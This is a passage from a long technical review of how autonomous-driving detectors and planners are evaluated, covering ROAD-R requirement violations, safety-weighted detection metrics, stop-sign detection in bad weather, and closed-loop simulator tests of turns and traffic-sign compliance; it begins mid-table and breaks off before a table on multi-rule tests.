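| Cyclist | 70.81% |
| Pedestrian | 69.66% |
| Pushing an object | 5.17% |
| Parking area | 0.03% |
| Emergency vehicle | 0% |

"Pushing an object" is the label for someone walking a bicycle, as the pedestrian killed in Tempe was. ROAD-R therefore shows that detectors with very uneven accuracy break the requirements nine times out of ten, and that the usual score does not reveal this. It does not show that a highly accurate detector would break them as often.

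### Omissions and contradictions

A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two requirements, because it has neither an agent nor a location. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention this for a threshold of 1.0, where no box has a label and every prediction breaks two. Their results look very similar at 0.9, where 99% of predictions violate requirements and most break about two.

Applying the published list by hand to a few boxes gives these counts:

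| Labels above the threshold | Requirements broken | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No agent, no location |
| Car | 2 | No action, no location |
| Moving away | 3 | No agent, no location, and nothing that could be moving |
| Traffic light, red, green | 1 | Two colours |
| Pedestrian, cyclist, moving towards, left pavement | 1 | Two agents |

An empty box adds twice as much to the average number of violations as a light reported as both red and green, so an engineer trying to lower that average would start with the empty boxes.

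Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a box. A model breaks an exclusion only when it gives a box two labels that exclude each other, so a higher threshold can remove contradictions but never add them. If the same boxes count at every threshold, the rise in the published curves from just over 90% to 99% must come from omissions. This is an inference from the curves, and it doesn't show how many of the violations at a threshold of 0.1 are contradictions.

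The appendix to *ROAD-R* has pictures of errors by all six models at a threshold of 0.5. Some boxes are labelled as both the car's own light and some other light, as both pedestrian and cyclist, or as on both the left and the right pavement. Other boxes have no agent or no location. Every model makes both kinds of error, but the pictures do not show how often.

Packo's thesis comes closest to an answer by counting only boxes with at least one label above the threshold. This changes the shape of the curve, so that the share of faulty predictions is lowest at thresholds around 0.3 to 0.4 and rises on either side, within a range of roughly 40% to 90%. The model breaks more exclusions at low thresholds because more labels pass, while at high thresholds boxes lose the agent or location labels they need.

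Packo suggests that the original count included the empty boxes, but did not have access to the code that produced it. The two counts also used different videos. The annotations for ROAD-R's four test videos are not public, so Packo trained on 15 of the remaining 18 and tested on three. Changing the videos could well shift the percentages, but it seems unlikely to turn a steadily rising curve into a U-shaped one, whereas the empty boxes explain that change directly. The empty boxes therefore probably make up much of the headline figure at high thresholds. The result is still poor without them, since about two in five predictions broke a requirement even at the best threshold.

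The number of empty boxes depends on the stage of detection at which they are counted. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives 55,000 as a common number of candidate boxes per frame. The detector deletes candidates with very low scores, removes overlapping duplicates, and then applies the confidence threshold. A program that counts just before the last step includes every remaining candidate whose labels all score below the threshold.

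A box that has labels can still break requirements if other labels are missing. In one of Packo's examples, the model boxed a pedestrian on the left pavement, but at a threshold of 0.5 the box's only label was "moving away", which breaks three requirements. "Pedestrian" scored 0.48, so a threshold of 0.45 would have included it and left only the location missing.

A second example shows the opposite effect. The model gave a cyclist at a junction scores of 0.79 for "cyclist", 0.56 for "pedestrian" and 0.52 for "pushing an object". With a threshold of 0.5, the box contains two contradictions, since a cyclist is not a pedestrian and cannot push an object. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes both, although the model is no better at recognising cyclists.

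### Measurements since 2022

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted a competition on the dataset in 2023. *ROAD-R 2023* (NeurIPS, 2023) describes two tasks, one asking for the best accuracy from partly labelled data and the other for systems whose predictions comply with the requirements. The organisers' *Getting Started* instructions say that entries to the second task received an F1 score at an overlap of 0.5 and that compliance was checked on set dates. This ranking compares systems after they have corrected their output, so it does not show how often the underlying detectors, which for some winners were newer ones such as YOLOv8, broke the requirements.

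The six architectures in ROAD-R date from 2017 to 2019, and Packo's count reuses one of them, so neither result carries over to a detector that a developer would put in a car in 2026. The developer would have to measure the newer detector to know whether it is much better or has the same fault in a form that this kind of count would miss.

### Repeating the count on another model

The 243 requirements are public, so a team can start with them and adapt them to its own labels and roads. It should first check them against the human labels, where every violation is either a labelling error or a bad requirement. In Britain, the team would allow a traffic light to be red and amber at the same time. It would also restore the rule that nothing can be moving towards and away at once, and would probably add a rule that a traffic light must have a colour unless it is unlit or hidden.

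The count also depends on the format of the model's output. Some detectors choose exactly one agent class for each box and one colour for each light. Such a model cannot break the 45 exclusions that cover pairs of agents or the three that cover pairs of colours. A count of zero for these 48 exclusions is a result of the format, not evidence of how well the model recognises lights. If the model scores red at 0.51 and green at 0.49, it outputs only "red", although the two scores are nearly equal. Logging the second-highest score reveals these cases.

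The most important violation figure is the one measured at the threshold the car will use, or at each label's own threshold if they differ. The report should also include figures for thresholds on either side. Otherwise a developer could test at the threshold with the fewest violations and run the car at another.

When choosing which boxes to count, it is reasonable to use those left after the detector has removed duplicates, report the empty ones in a separate column, and match all of them against the human labels. An empty box over a pedestrian is a missed detection and should be counted under recall, while one over a patch of wall is harmless.

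The ROAD-R list makes the remaining violations easy to sort. If a box breaks any of the 214 exclusions, it contains a contradiction. If it breaks only requirements from the other 29, a label is missing. This works because every action with an unsuitable agent also breaks an exclusion. A car labelled as crossing, for instance, breaks both the rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross and the exclusion between "car" and "crossing". Some boxes have both a contradiction and a missing label, like that of Packo's cyclist, which had no location. These should count under both headings.

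The team then has to decide which contradictions could change what the car does, and rank those highest. A light for the car's own lane labelled both red and green belongs near the top. So does a box labelled as both the car's own light and another lane's, because the car may follow the wrong signal. A box labelled as both a pedestrian and a cyclist matters if the prediction module predicts different movement for the two. An amber light labelled as overtaking probably matters less, if the planner still treats it as a light. The ranking depends on the planner, and a team that is unsure can give the planner the contradictory labels and see what it does.

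Evaluators should report how often a model breaks each requirement, as a share of the cases in which it could have done so. If a test contains 10,000 boxes, 200 of which are traffic lights, and the model labels 20 of those lights both red and green, it contradicts itself on 0.2% of all boxes but 10% of the lights. The three measures in *ROAD-R* cannot show the 10% rate, because they pool all the requirements or record only whether a model ever broke each one.

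Counting lights as well as frames also helps. Packo processed the ROAD-R videos at 12 images a second, so 20 faulty boxes could be 20 different lights, each wrong for a single frame, or one light that stays wrong for 1.7 seconds. A filter that compares a few frames in a row would remove most of the single-frame errors. It would not correct the light that stays wrong, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds.

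## Measuring whether the hazards that matter are detected

A detector can miss a pedestrian entirely without violating any ROAD-R requirement. Recall counts such misses, but evaluators usually compute it frame by frame, so it does not show whether the detector reported each person in time for the car to stop.

### One pedestrian over twenty frames

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians, one after another, come into view 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. At ten frames a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between frames and is less than 14 metres from the pedestrian by the twentieth frame. Two detectors, A and B, each report the pedestrian in 95% of the 20,000 frames. A's misses are spread at random across the frames, while B misses 50 of the pedestrians in all twenty frames and detects everyone else in every frame.

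The chance that A misses a given pedestrian in all 20 frames is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. B misses one pedestrian in twenty in every frame. The difference is almost as large for detecting pedestrians in time to stop. If the tracker waits for three detections in a row, this car needs its first detection at about 27 metres to stop on a dry road, so the run of three has to start within the first ten frames. A fails to do this for about one pedestrian in 10,000.

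| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall per frame | 95% | 95% |
| Pedestrians detected at least once | practically 100% | 95% |
| Pedestrians missed for three or more frames in a row | 0.2% | 5% |
| Pedestrians confirmed in time to stop | 99.99% | 95% |

The second row is per-encounter recall, which counts each approach to a pedestrian once. It shows that B misses some pedestrians entirely, but a detector that first reported every pedestrian in the twentieth frame would still score 100%, even though the car could not stop for any of them. A report should therefore also include the distance at first detection, given as the share of all pedestrians first detected beyond 27 metres. An average distance would leave out the 50 people B never detects, because they have no first-detection distance. The longest gap in detection also matters, since a tracker may discard a pedestrian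 whom the detector loses for too long.

Real detectors can miss the same object for many seconds at a time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle almost straight ahead in the test car's lane that BEVFusion, a detector using cameras and lidar, missed for about 16 seconds. In another recording, BEVFusion missed a lead vehicle for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two frames a second. An object counts as missed if no predicted box has its centre within two metres of the object's true centre, so the detector may have reported something nearby. Even so, random misses at close to the detector's average rate would almost never produce a run this long.

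### Boxes placed too far away

A detector can also report a vehicle but put it in the wrong place. A box one metre too far away has the same IoU as a box one metre too near, although only the first could make the car brake too late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, proposed an early metric that treats the two errors differently:

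score = IoGT(camera view) × min(1, true distance / predicted distance) × IoGT(from above)

IoGT is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, and the distances run from the car to the nearest corner of each box. If a vehicle is 4 metres long and its rear is 10 metres ahead, a detector that places it a metre too far away gets a distance term of 10/11, or 0.91, and an IoGT of 0.75. A detector that places it a metre too near gets a distance term of 1 but the same IoGT, so the cautious error also loses points.

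A later version, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), drops the view from above and compares three distances instead of one:

USC = IoGT(camera view) × ∛(r₁·r₂·r₃), with each r = min(1, true distance / predicted distance)

The three ratios cover the nearest corner and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) prints "max" instead of "min", but it describes a score that stops at 1 once the prediction is no farther than the object, which only works with "min". USC does not weight objects by speed or class. The 2022 paper justifies this by arguing that a car should avoid hitting anything.

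USC scores only objects that the detector found. NDS-USC also accounts for misses and false alarms by averaging USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. In the original tests on nuScenes, the camera-based detector PETR scored 52.07 on NDS, while its rival PGD scored 48.87 even after extra training. Without that training, PGD scored 64.19 on NDS-USC, about the same as PETR's 64.10. Although PETR led on NDS, its boxes were more often too far away or too small than PGD's.

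The effect was larger in a test of roadside sensors, where Liao and colleagues used an overlap measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. Adding roadside lidar to the car's own lidar raised mAP from 56.98 to 67.49 with ordinary overlap, but only from 55.09 to 55.76 with the weighted measure. The model using both lidar sources found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

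### Weights for speed, injury and weather

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for speed, object class and road surface. The metric was presented at a conference in 2020, and the paper was posted in 2025. It first predicts where every object will be over a period 1.1 times the car's braking time. At 50 km/h, that period is about 2.5 seconds if the car brakes at 6 m/s² and 3.8 seconds on a wet road at 4 m/s², so the metric considers more objects in rain. An undetected object is critical if it would come within a safety distance taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe driving.

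The detection score for each frame is then

S_D = f_c × f_t × (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA is one minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false alarms) to real objects. MODP is the average IoU of the detected objects, minus a penalty for badly fitting boxes that is larger for closer objects. The time factor f_t gives full credit for detecting an object within 0.1 seconds of its becoming critical and none once the car's braking time has passed. The collision factor f_c depends on the impact speed and on whether the object is a vehicle or an unprotected person. It is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for likely minor injuries, 0.5 for likely serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The missed object with the lowest value determines f_c for the whole frame. In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms but scored zero because one of the four it missed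 was a cyclist on a collision course.

Volk and colleagues ran three detectors, all now old, on KITTI and three simulated scenes. Each table cell gives the mAP followed by the safety score.

| Test | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
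| Rural road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

The order changed in all four tests. On the motorway, RRC went from last to first despite a recall of only 4%, apparently because the few vehicles it found were the ones the car could hit. Its score of 0.19 and the other two scores all fall in the metric's lowest band, "high risk of fatality", so a buyer who chose the top-ranked option would still get one that fails. The rural scene contained only two objects, one of them far away. The formula accounts for wet roads, but none of the published scores come from rain or snow.

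EPSM, the 2025 metric whose F1 comparison appeared earlier, replaces the yes-or-no test of criticality with a sliding scale. Gamerdinger and colleagues start from time to collision (TTC), the seconds until the car and the object meet if both keep going as they are:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3·(TTC − 2.5)))

An object's criticality is 0.99 at one second from impact, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Time to collision ignores anything that will narrowly miss the car, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also points out. EPSM therefore also scores the time and distance of the closest encounter and keeps the highest value. But the formula as printed takes the larger of the time and distance scores, so a car that will pass 30 metres away in one second counts as almost fully critical.

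For pedestrians, EPSM sets C to 1 within a circle whose radius is the distance they could walk in four seconds, about five to six metres. The radius does not depend on the car's speed, although a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to detect the pedestrian from 27 metres away. Anyone adopting the metric should also score pedestrians outside the circle, for whom the published rule gives no value.

The second factor is severity, I, which comes from statistical models of injuries in real crashes. For a pedestrian, it depends on age and impact speed. With speed in km/h, the formulas give a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h an 80% chance of death or serious injury, which converts to a severity of 0.64. At 30 km/h, the severity is 0.27. Each missed object gets the weight w = C × I, and the score for the frame is

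S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16C₀ + 4C₁ + C₂ + …)

where object 0 is the worst miss and object 1 the next worst. Suppose a frame has 20 objects, with that pedestrian on a collision course and 19 vehicles of criticality 0.1. If the detector misses only the pedestrian, S is 0.44. If it misses only one of the vehicles, S is about 0.9. Recall is 95% both times.

EPSM then combines this score with one for lane detection. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested it on 4,995 frames from accident scenarios. Average recall was 95.0%, while the object score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. Because the detections were simulated, the test does not show how EPSM's ranking of real detectors would compare with rankings by mAP or F1.

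### Measuring a miss in braking

Kaul and colleagues avoid injury scores and instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object it has missed. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2·(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching someone standing in the road at 50 km/h would need 2.7 m/s² from 40 metres, 6.1 m/s² from 20 metres and 8.9 m/s² from 15 metres. Their metric for misses also allows for the object's own acceleration, and records the highest value over the time the detector misses it. They call a miss critical from 4 m/s² upwards. For phantom objects, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for nothing.

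They applied this to three detectors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, for cars and trucks only. Ranking the detectors by critical misses gave the same order as ranking them by recall, for both classes on both datasets. The order did change for phantoms. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total loss of speed.

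Kaul and colleagues explain that the counts of critical misses are much too high. Before calculating the braking, they check whether the two vehicles could meet, given how fast each can accelerate. This check ignores lanes and road edges, and it lets through 98% of missed objects. Roughly 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which assumes that everyone keeps their current motion, lets through only 2%, but it would overlook a car about to turn. They recommend using the metric to find failures worth examining, and advise against using it to certify a system.

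### Stop signs in rain, fog and behind an ambulance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) directly measured how far a car was from a stop sign when the sign was detected. In the CARLA simulator, the car approached at 30 mph (48 km/h), a speed from which it needs 25.55 metres to stop on dry asphalt. The study ran 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstructions. Five detectors scored each image, and the sign counted as recognised when their mean confidence reached 0.75.

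In clear conditions with nothing in the way, it did so well before the stopping distance. These are some of the failures:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
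| Night, cloud, moderate rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, extreme rain, fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 19.5 m briefly, then about 8 m |

The ambulance accounts for most of the delay in the first four rows, since bad weather added only another metre or two. The car would have had to approach at about 31 km/h to stop within 13.5 metres. In the last row, the detectors recognised the sign and then lost it, which would not show up if only the first detection were reported. Fog and darkness were the most damaging weather conditions across the wider set of scenarios.

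Vassilev and colleagues kept the stopping distance at 25.55 metres even in the rain. By their own formula, it roughly doubles on wet asphalt, to about 51 metres, so the detectors in the third row were late by nearly 40 metres rather than 14. However, averaging confidence over five models is a demanding test. If three models are 95% confident and two detect nothing, the mean is 57% and the sign counts as unrecognised. The models had also learned from a general photo collection, so a detector trained on driving images might do better. The researchers picked the cases in the table as examples of failure, so the table does not show how often detection fails. In a few runs with a real vehicle, detection also got worse in difficult conditions.

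Results on stop signs do not carry over to people, whose appearance varies far more with size, clothing and posture. A test on pedestrians has to include a separate figure for each group, because small groups barely affect the average. If children make up 5% of the pedestrians encountered, and a detector finds 80% of children and 99% of adults in time, the combined figure is 98%. Separate figures are also needed for wheelchair users, people in dark clothing at night and anything rare in the training data, such as a fallen load.

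### Whether the scores predict crashes

One objection to all safety-weighted metrics is that the designer picks the weights. The crash data don't require the worst miss to count 16 times and the next worst four times. The verbal labels for scores are also the designer's choice. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while EPSM, which adapts their scale, calls the same range "bad", and both explain it as a low probability of minor injuries. Missing the pedestrian in the example above scored 0.44, which is in that range, even though he had an 80% chance of death or serious injury.

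EPSM takes age into account and rates failing to detect a child as less severe than failing to detect an adult, because the same impact is more likely to kill an older person. At 50 km/h, its formulas give a missed eight-year-old a severity of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the 40-year-old and 0.74 for an 80-year-old. Many parents would reject this ranking. It is defensible as a forecast of injury, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whether a developer should care less about missing a child.

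Going back to mAP would still involve a choice of weights, and a worse one, because mAP gives every object of a class the same weight. An assessor can recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights. If the order of two detectors depends on whether the factor is 16 or 8, the metric hasn't shown which is better. The report should also include the distance at first detection, which needs no such weights, whichever score the developer prefers.

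Evidence that the scores track driving outcomes is encouraging but limited. Liao and colleagues report how strongly four metrics correlated with the collision rate when a simulated car drove with different detectors: 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for both NDS and the USC average, and 0.93 for NDS-USC, which they designed themselves. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) offers partial support. It tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in CARLA and also found that NDS predicted driving better than average precision.

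A correlation across detectors doesn't show how many crashes a better score would prevent. Liao and colleagues use an assumed correlation of 0.8 to estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They multiply the correlation by the ratio of two standard deviations, one for the perception score and one for yearly collisions. For collisions, they use the ordinary chance variation in a yearly count. That variation would exist even if every car kept the same detector, so it cannot show the effect of changing the detector. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and the estimate should not be used as evidence in a safety argument.

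Another approach weights perception errors by how much they change a planner's output. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) compares a planner's output given the detected objects with its output given the true ones. In scenes where this metric disagreed with standard ones, people agreed with it 79% of the time. Such a metric needs no hand-picked weights, but it can miss errors when the planner is flawed. If the planner would have ignored a cyclist anyway, failing to detect the cyclist doesn't affect the score. Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on planner-centric metrics alone.

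Comparing plans also suggests a way to test end-to-end driving models, including those built on vision-language models, that output only a path and so have no detection boxes to score. A tester can run the same simulated scene with and without the pedestrian and record how far the car is from the pedestrian when its planned path or speed first differs between the two runs. But this distance is an offline measurement. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that offline errors correlated with closed-loop results even more weakly than earlier studies had reported. A metric based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%. The tester has to let the model keep driving to find out whether the car actually stops for the pedestrian.

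## Testing traffic-rule compliance in simulation

Whether a car obeys a traffic rule depends on what it does over several seconds, and in a recorded drive the human driver has already determined most of that. Suppose a tester replays a human drive up to a stop sign and has the model produce a plan at each moment. Because the human braked, the car is already slowing near the sign, and a model that merely continues this motion appears to obey. If the model had been driving, it might never have started to brake. To find out, the tester has to let the model drive in a scene where breaking the rule is possible and would give it an advantage.

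### What a recording settles in advance

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested four published driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. The tests came from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark of four-second plans, and covered the 2,406 cases in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far as the driver in the same direction and passed NAVSIM's checks for collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The models succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases.

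These cases required little decision-making from the models. In about half of them, the car was already turning when the plan began, and 99 to 100% of those plans continued the turn, even from a model that received no route. NAVSIM also supplies a navigation command derived from where the human driver went next, and that command matched the direction of the turn in 97% of cases.

Gao and colleagues then had the same models drive in simulation. They collected 269 turns of about 90 degrees from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives and render camera images from wherever the model has steered the car. A model fails a turn if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. The table shows the share of turns passed.

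| Model | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68% | 9% | 33% |
| DrivoR | 54% | 13% | 38% |
| garage | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| AutoVLA | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| Replay of the human drive | 88% | 100% | 89% |

Many of the failures begin with a small heading error that the model makes inside the junction and does not correct. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry on turns that three models had passed. Each model then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, always with the car pointing towards one particular side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs. NAVSIM's recorded frames contain no such errors, because each starts from the human driver's position and heading. NAVSIM's second version adds views rendered near the human's path, but the model's steering never determines the next view it receives.

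The choice of simulator also affects the pass rate. For each of five models, the developer had used one of the three simulators to train the model or report results. These models passed 64% of turns on that simulator but only 36% on the other two. An assessor should therefore test on at least one simulator that the developer did not use.

Gao and colleagues pass a turn if the car gets round the corner, even if it runs a red light or crosses a lane marking, so these pass rates do not measure whether the car drives legally. They counted red lights separately on Odyssey, in one run per model. Five published models and one of their own ran between 32% (garage, 18 of 57) and 59% (AutoVLA, 32 of 54) of the red lights they met. The NAVSIM measure does fail a plan for running a red light, and a closed-loop measure that did the same could only widen the gap between the two measures.

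Open-loop tests can catch some rule violations. NAVSIM, for example, can check whether a four-second plan crosses a red light, but four seconds is too short to show whether a car waits half a minute behind a school bus. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-loop tests cannot capture rule violations at all, which is slightly too strong. It also points out that most simulators built from recordings contain no usable record of signs and road markings, so a program cannot look up what the law required at that spot.

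### Building a test that can catch a violation

Smirnova and colleagues built the missing layer for 34 traffic signs in MetaDrive, an open-source simulator. Each sign has a checker, a program that runs during the drive and records a violation as soon as the car breaks the rule. The checker does the same job as a temporal formula, using the simulator's true positions and speeds. For example, the crosswalk checker tests whether the car yields to pedestrians, and the detour checker tests whether it changes lane to pass the obstacle.

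The signs come from the Russian traffic code, which follows the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. Smirnova and colleagues kept the 34 signs that impose a duty on every driver and are found on Moscow streets. They left out warnings and signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles. In the six other countries they examined, the share of the 34 signs with an equivalent ranges from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey. Some signs share a test, such as a speed limit and the sign that ends it, so there are 29 types of scenario.

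A checker is useless in a scene where nothing can go wrong. If the main road is empty, a car that ignores a give-way sign forces nobody to brake, and if the posted limit is higher than the car's usual speed, every car obeys it. Smirnova and colleagues therefore designed each scene to tempt the planner:

- At a junction where the car must yield, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the car approaches.
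- Where a sign forbids a turn or an entry, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination, and a longer lawful route also exists.
- At crosswalks, some pedestrians arrive late and others follow one another in groups, so that a car that sets off after the first person meets the next.

The streets come from 26,020 fragments of real Moscow maps, with the signs added afterwards. Each scenario type uses 100 of these fragments, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and each fragment has ten variants that differ in traffic, starting lane, starting speed and route length. In total, there are 23,200 training scenes and 5,800 test scenes. The 200 test scenes per type are enough to expose a serious fault, but far too few to show a very low violation rate.

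The measure must also avoid rewarding a car that fails to finish its route. A parked car breaks hardly any rules, and a car that crashes before a forbidden turn never makes the turn. Smirnova and colleagues count a scene as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. They average this success rate over the 29 types so that each rule counts equally.

None of the 34 signs covers the school bus, but an engineer could build a test for it in the same way. The checker would combine the formulas for stopping and for staying stopped. To make a violation more likely, the scene would have an empty lane beside the bus, other cars driving past it, and lights that flash for longer than in the training data. The car would succeed only if it stopped in time, waited until the lights went off and then finished its route.

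### Results on the 34 signs

Smirnova and colleagues tested eight standard planners. Five are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a fixed formula for following the car in front. The other three are learned. PPO and CaRL were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and PlanT-2 was trained by imitation. The last five columns of the table show how often the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

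| Planner | Driving score | Arrived | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All 29 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 35.7 | 66.4% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| CaRL | 39.6 | 73.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 35.6 | 67.9% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| PlanT-2 | 28.6 | 56.1% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 74.8% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
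| IDM with rules imposed | 78.2 | 79.2% | 81.2% | 94.8% | 88.3% | 59.7% | 76.9% |
| CaRL with rules imposed | 80.9 | 81.3% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

Joint success ranged from 2.9% to 9.0% across all eight standard planners. CaRL's results show why the measure needs to include both arrival and compliance with traffic rules. CaRL reached its destination in nearly three-quarters of the scenes, but fewer than one in twenty of those arrivals were lawful.

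To create lawful drives for training, Smirnova and colleagues first imposed the rules on each standard planner. Wherever a sign applies, a program outside the planner enforces the rule by restricting what the planner may do, for example by braking hard before a stop line. They ran all eight restricted planners on the training scenes and kept only drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. From these, they selected up to two per scene for speed and comfort, which yielded 36,828 drives.

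They then fine-tuned PlanT-2 on these drives. They gave the model the type of each sign as a new input and a memory of the sign in force, so that a speed limit still applied after the car passed the sign. These additions made the network only 0.4% larger. In scenes with forbidden roads, the route given to the model still led down the forbidden road, but the example drive took the lawful one, so the model had to use the sign to choose correctly. Joint success rose from 5.9% to 72.3% on streets not seen in training, although the signs and the methods of inducing violations were the same as in training.

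To check whether fine-tuning had taught the model to use the signs or had only improved its driving in general, Smirnova and colleagues removed the identity of every sign in 580 of the test scenes, one for each test map, leaving the plates in place as nameless objects. Joint success fell from 72.8% to 15.4% overall and from 83.8% to 5.6% on obstacle scenes, so the model was clearly using the signs.

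In most of its remaining failures, the fine-tuned model obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the 5,800 scenes, while the model violated the sign in 3.4%. Compliance alone can therefore be misleading. The model never violated one mandatory-direction sign, but it reached its destination in only 36% of the scenes with that sign, collided in 37.5% and drove off the road in 28.5%.

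The 3.4% violation rate also averages over very different rules. At crosswalks and roundabouts, the fine-tuned model broke the rule in almost one in five scenes. An assessor who saw only the overall compliance rate of 96.6% would not learn that the model often fails to yield to pedestrians.

Even the overall violation rate is uncertain. It corresponds to 198 violations in 5,800 scenes, so the 580 scenes used for the sign-removal test should contain about 20. But the model violated the rule in about 56 of those scenes (9.7%) with its sign inputs intact. Smirnova and colleagues do not explain the difference. Joint success is about 72% in both sets, so it is the safer figure to quote.

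### What the low scores measure

Smirnova and colleagues present the benchmark as evidence that planners with strong standard scores still break traffic rules. Their results give limited support for this, because the standard planners drove poorly overall. Their driving scores were only 27 to 40, and PlanT-2 collided in 43% of scenes.

Unfamiliar surroundings may be part of the reason. CaRL scored 40 in the traffic-sign scenes, but when Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran it on Bench2Drive in *Comfortably Stuck*, its driving score was 82. The two scores may be calculated differently, but a gap this wide suggests that CaRL had trouble with more than the signs.

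The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules. A planner that follows its assigned route without knowing about a no-entry sign will drive past it every time, so a routing score of zero should be expected. Without sign identities, even the fine-tuned model scored only 15.4%, not far above the standard planners. The IDM formula, which involves no learning, reached 76.9% once a program imposed the rules on it, more than the fine-tuned network. The low scores therefore show how planners perform when they aren't given the rules, and are not evidence that learned planners are incapable of following them.

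The simulator supplied each sign's type and posted value, so the fine-tuned model never had to recognise a sign in an image. In a real car, a perception model would have to do this, and it would sometimes fail. If it missed one sign in ten, and the planner then performed as it did with sign identities removed, joint success on the 580 scenes would fall from 72.8% to about 67%. Misreading a sign could be worse than missing it, because the planner would then obey the wrong rule. The benchmark also covers only rules that have a sign, and mostly tests one rule at a time.

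Smirnova and colleagues also asked whether an ordinary score could replace rule checks. Across the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one, driving score was no guide to joint success (rank correlation −0.20). Planners with lower collision rates, however, tended to have higher joint success (rank correlation −0.93).

The evidence for both correlations is limited. Five of the nine planners are versions of one formula, and eight of the nine score between 2.9% and 9.0%. Without the fine-tuned model, which ranks first on both measures, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 for driving score. The correlation for collision rate is more robust, at about −0.87. On routing scenes, however, collision rate's correlation with success was only 0.07. A car can drive the wrong way down an empty one-way street without hitting anything, so each rule still needs its own checker.

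### Several rules at once

Traffic rules can conflict, as when a car has a green light but needs to pull over for an ambulance behind it. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle combinations of rules, since some new driving models contain a language model. They split the driving rules of five countries into single statements, combined both compatible and conflicting ones, and used software to build matching scenes in CARLA. Each model saw four frames of a scene and chose one of four answers. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 14 models and of one of the smallest.

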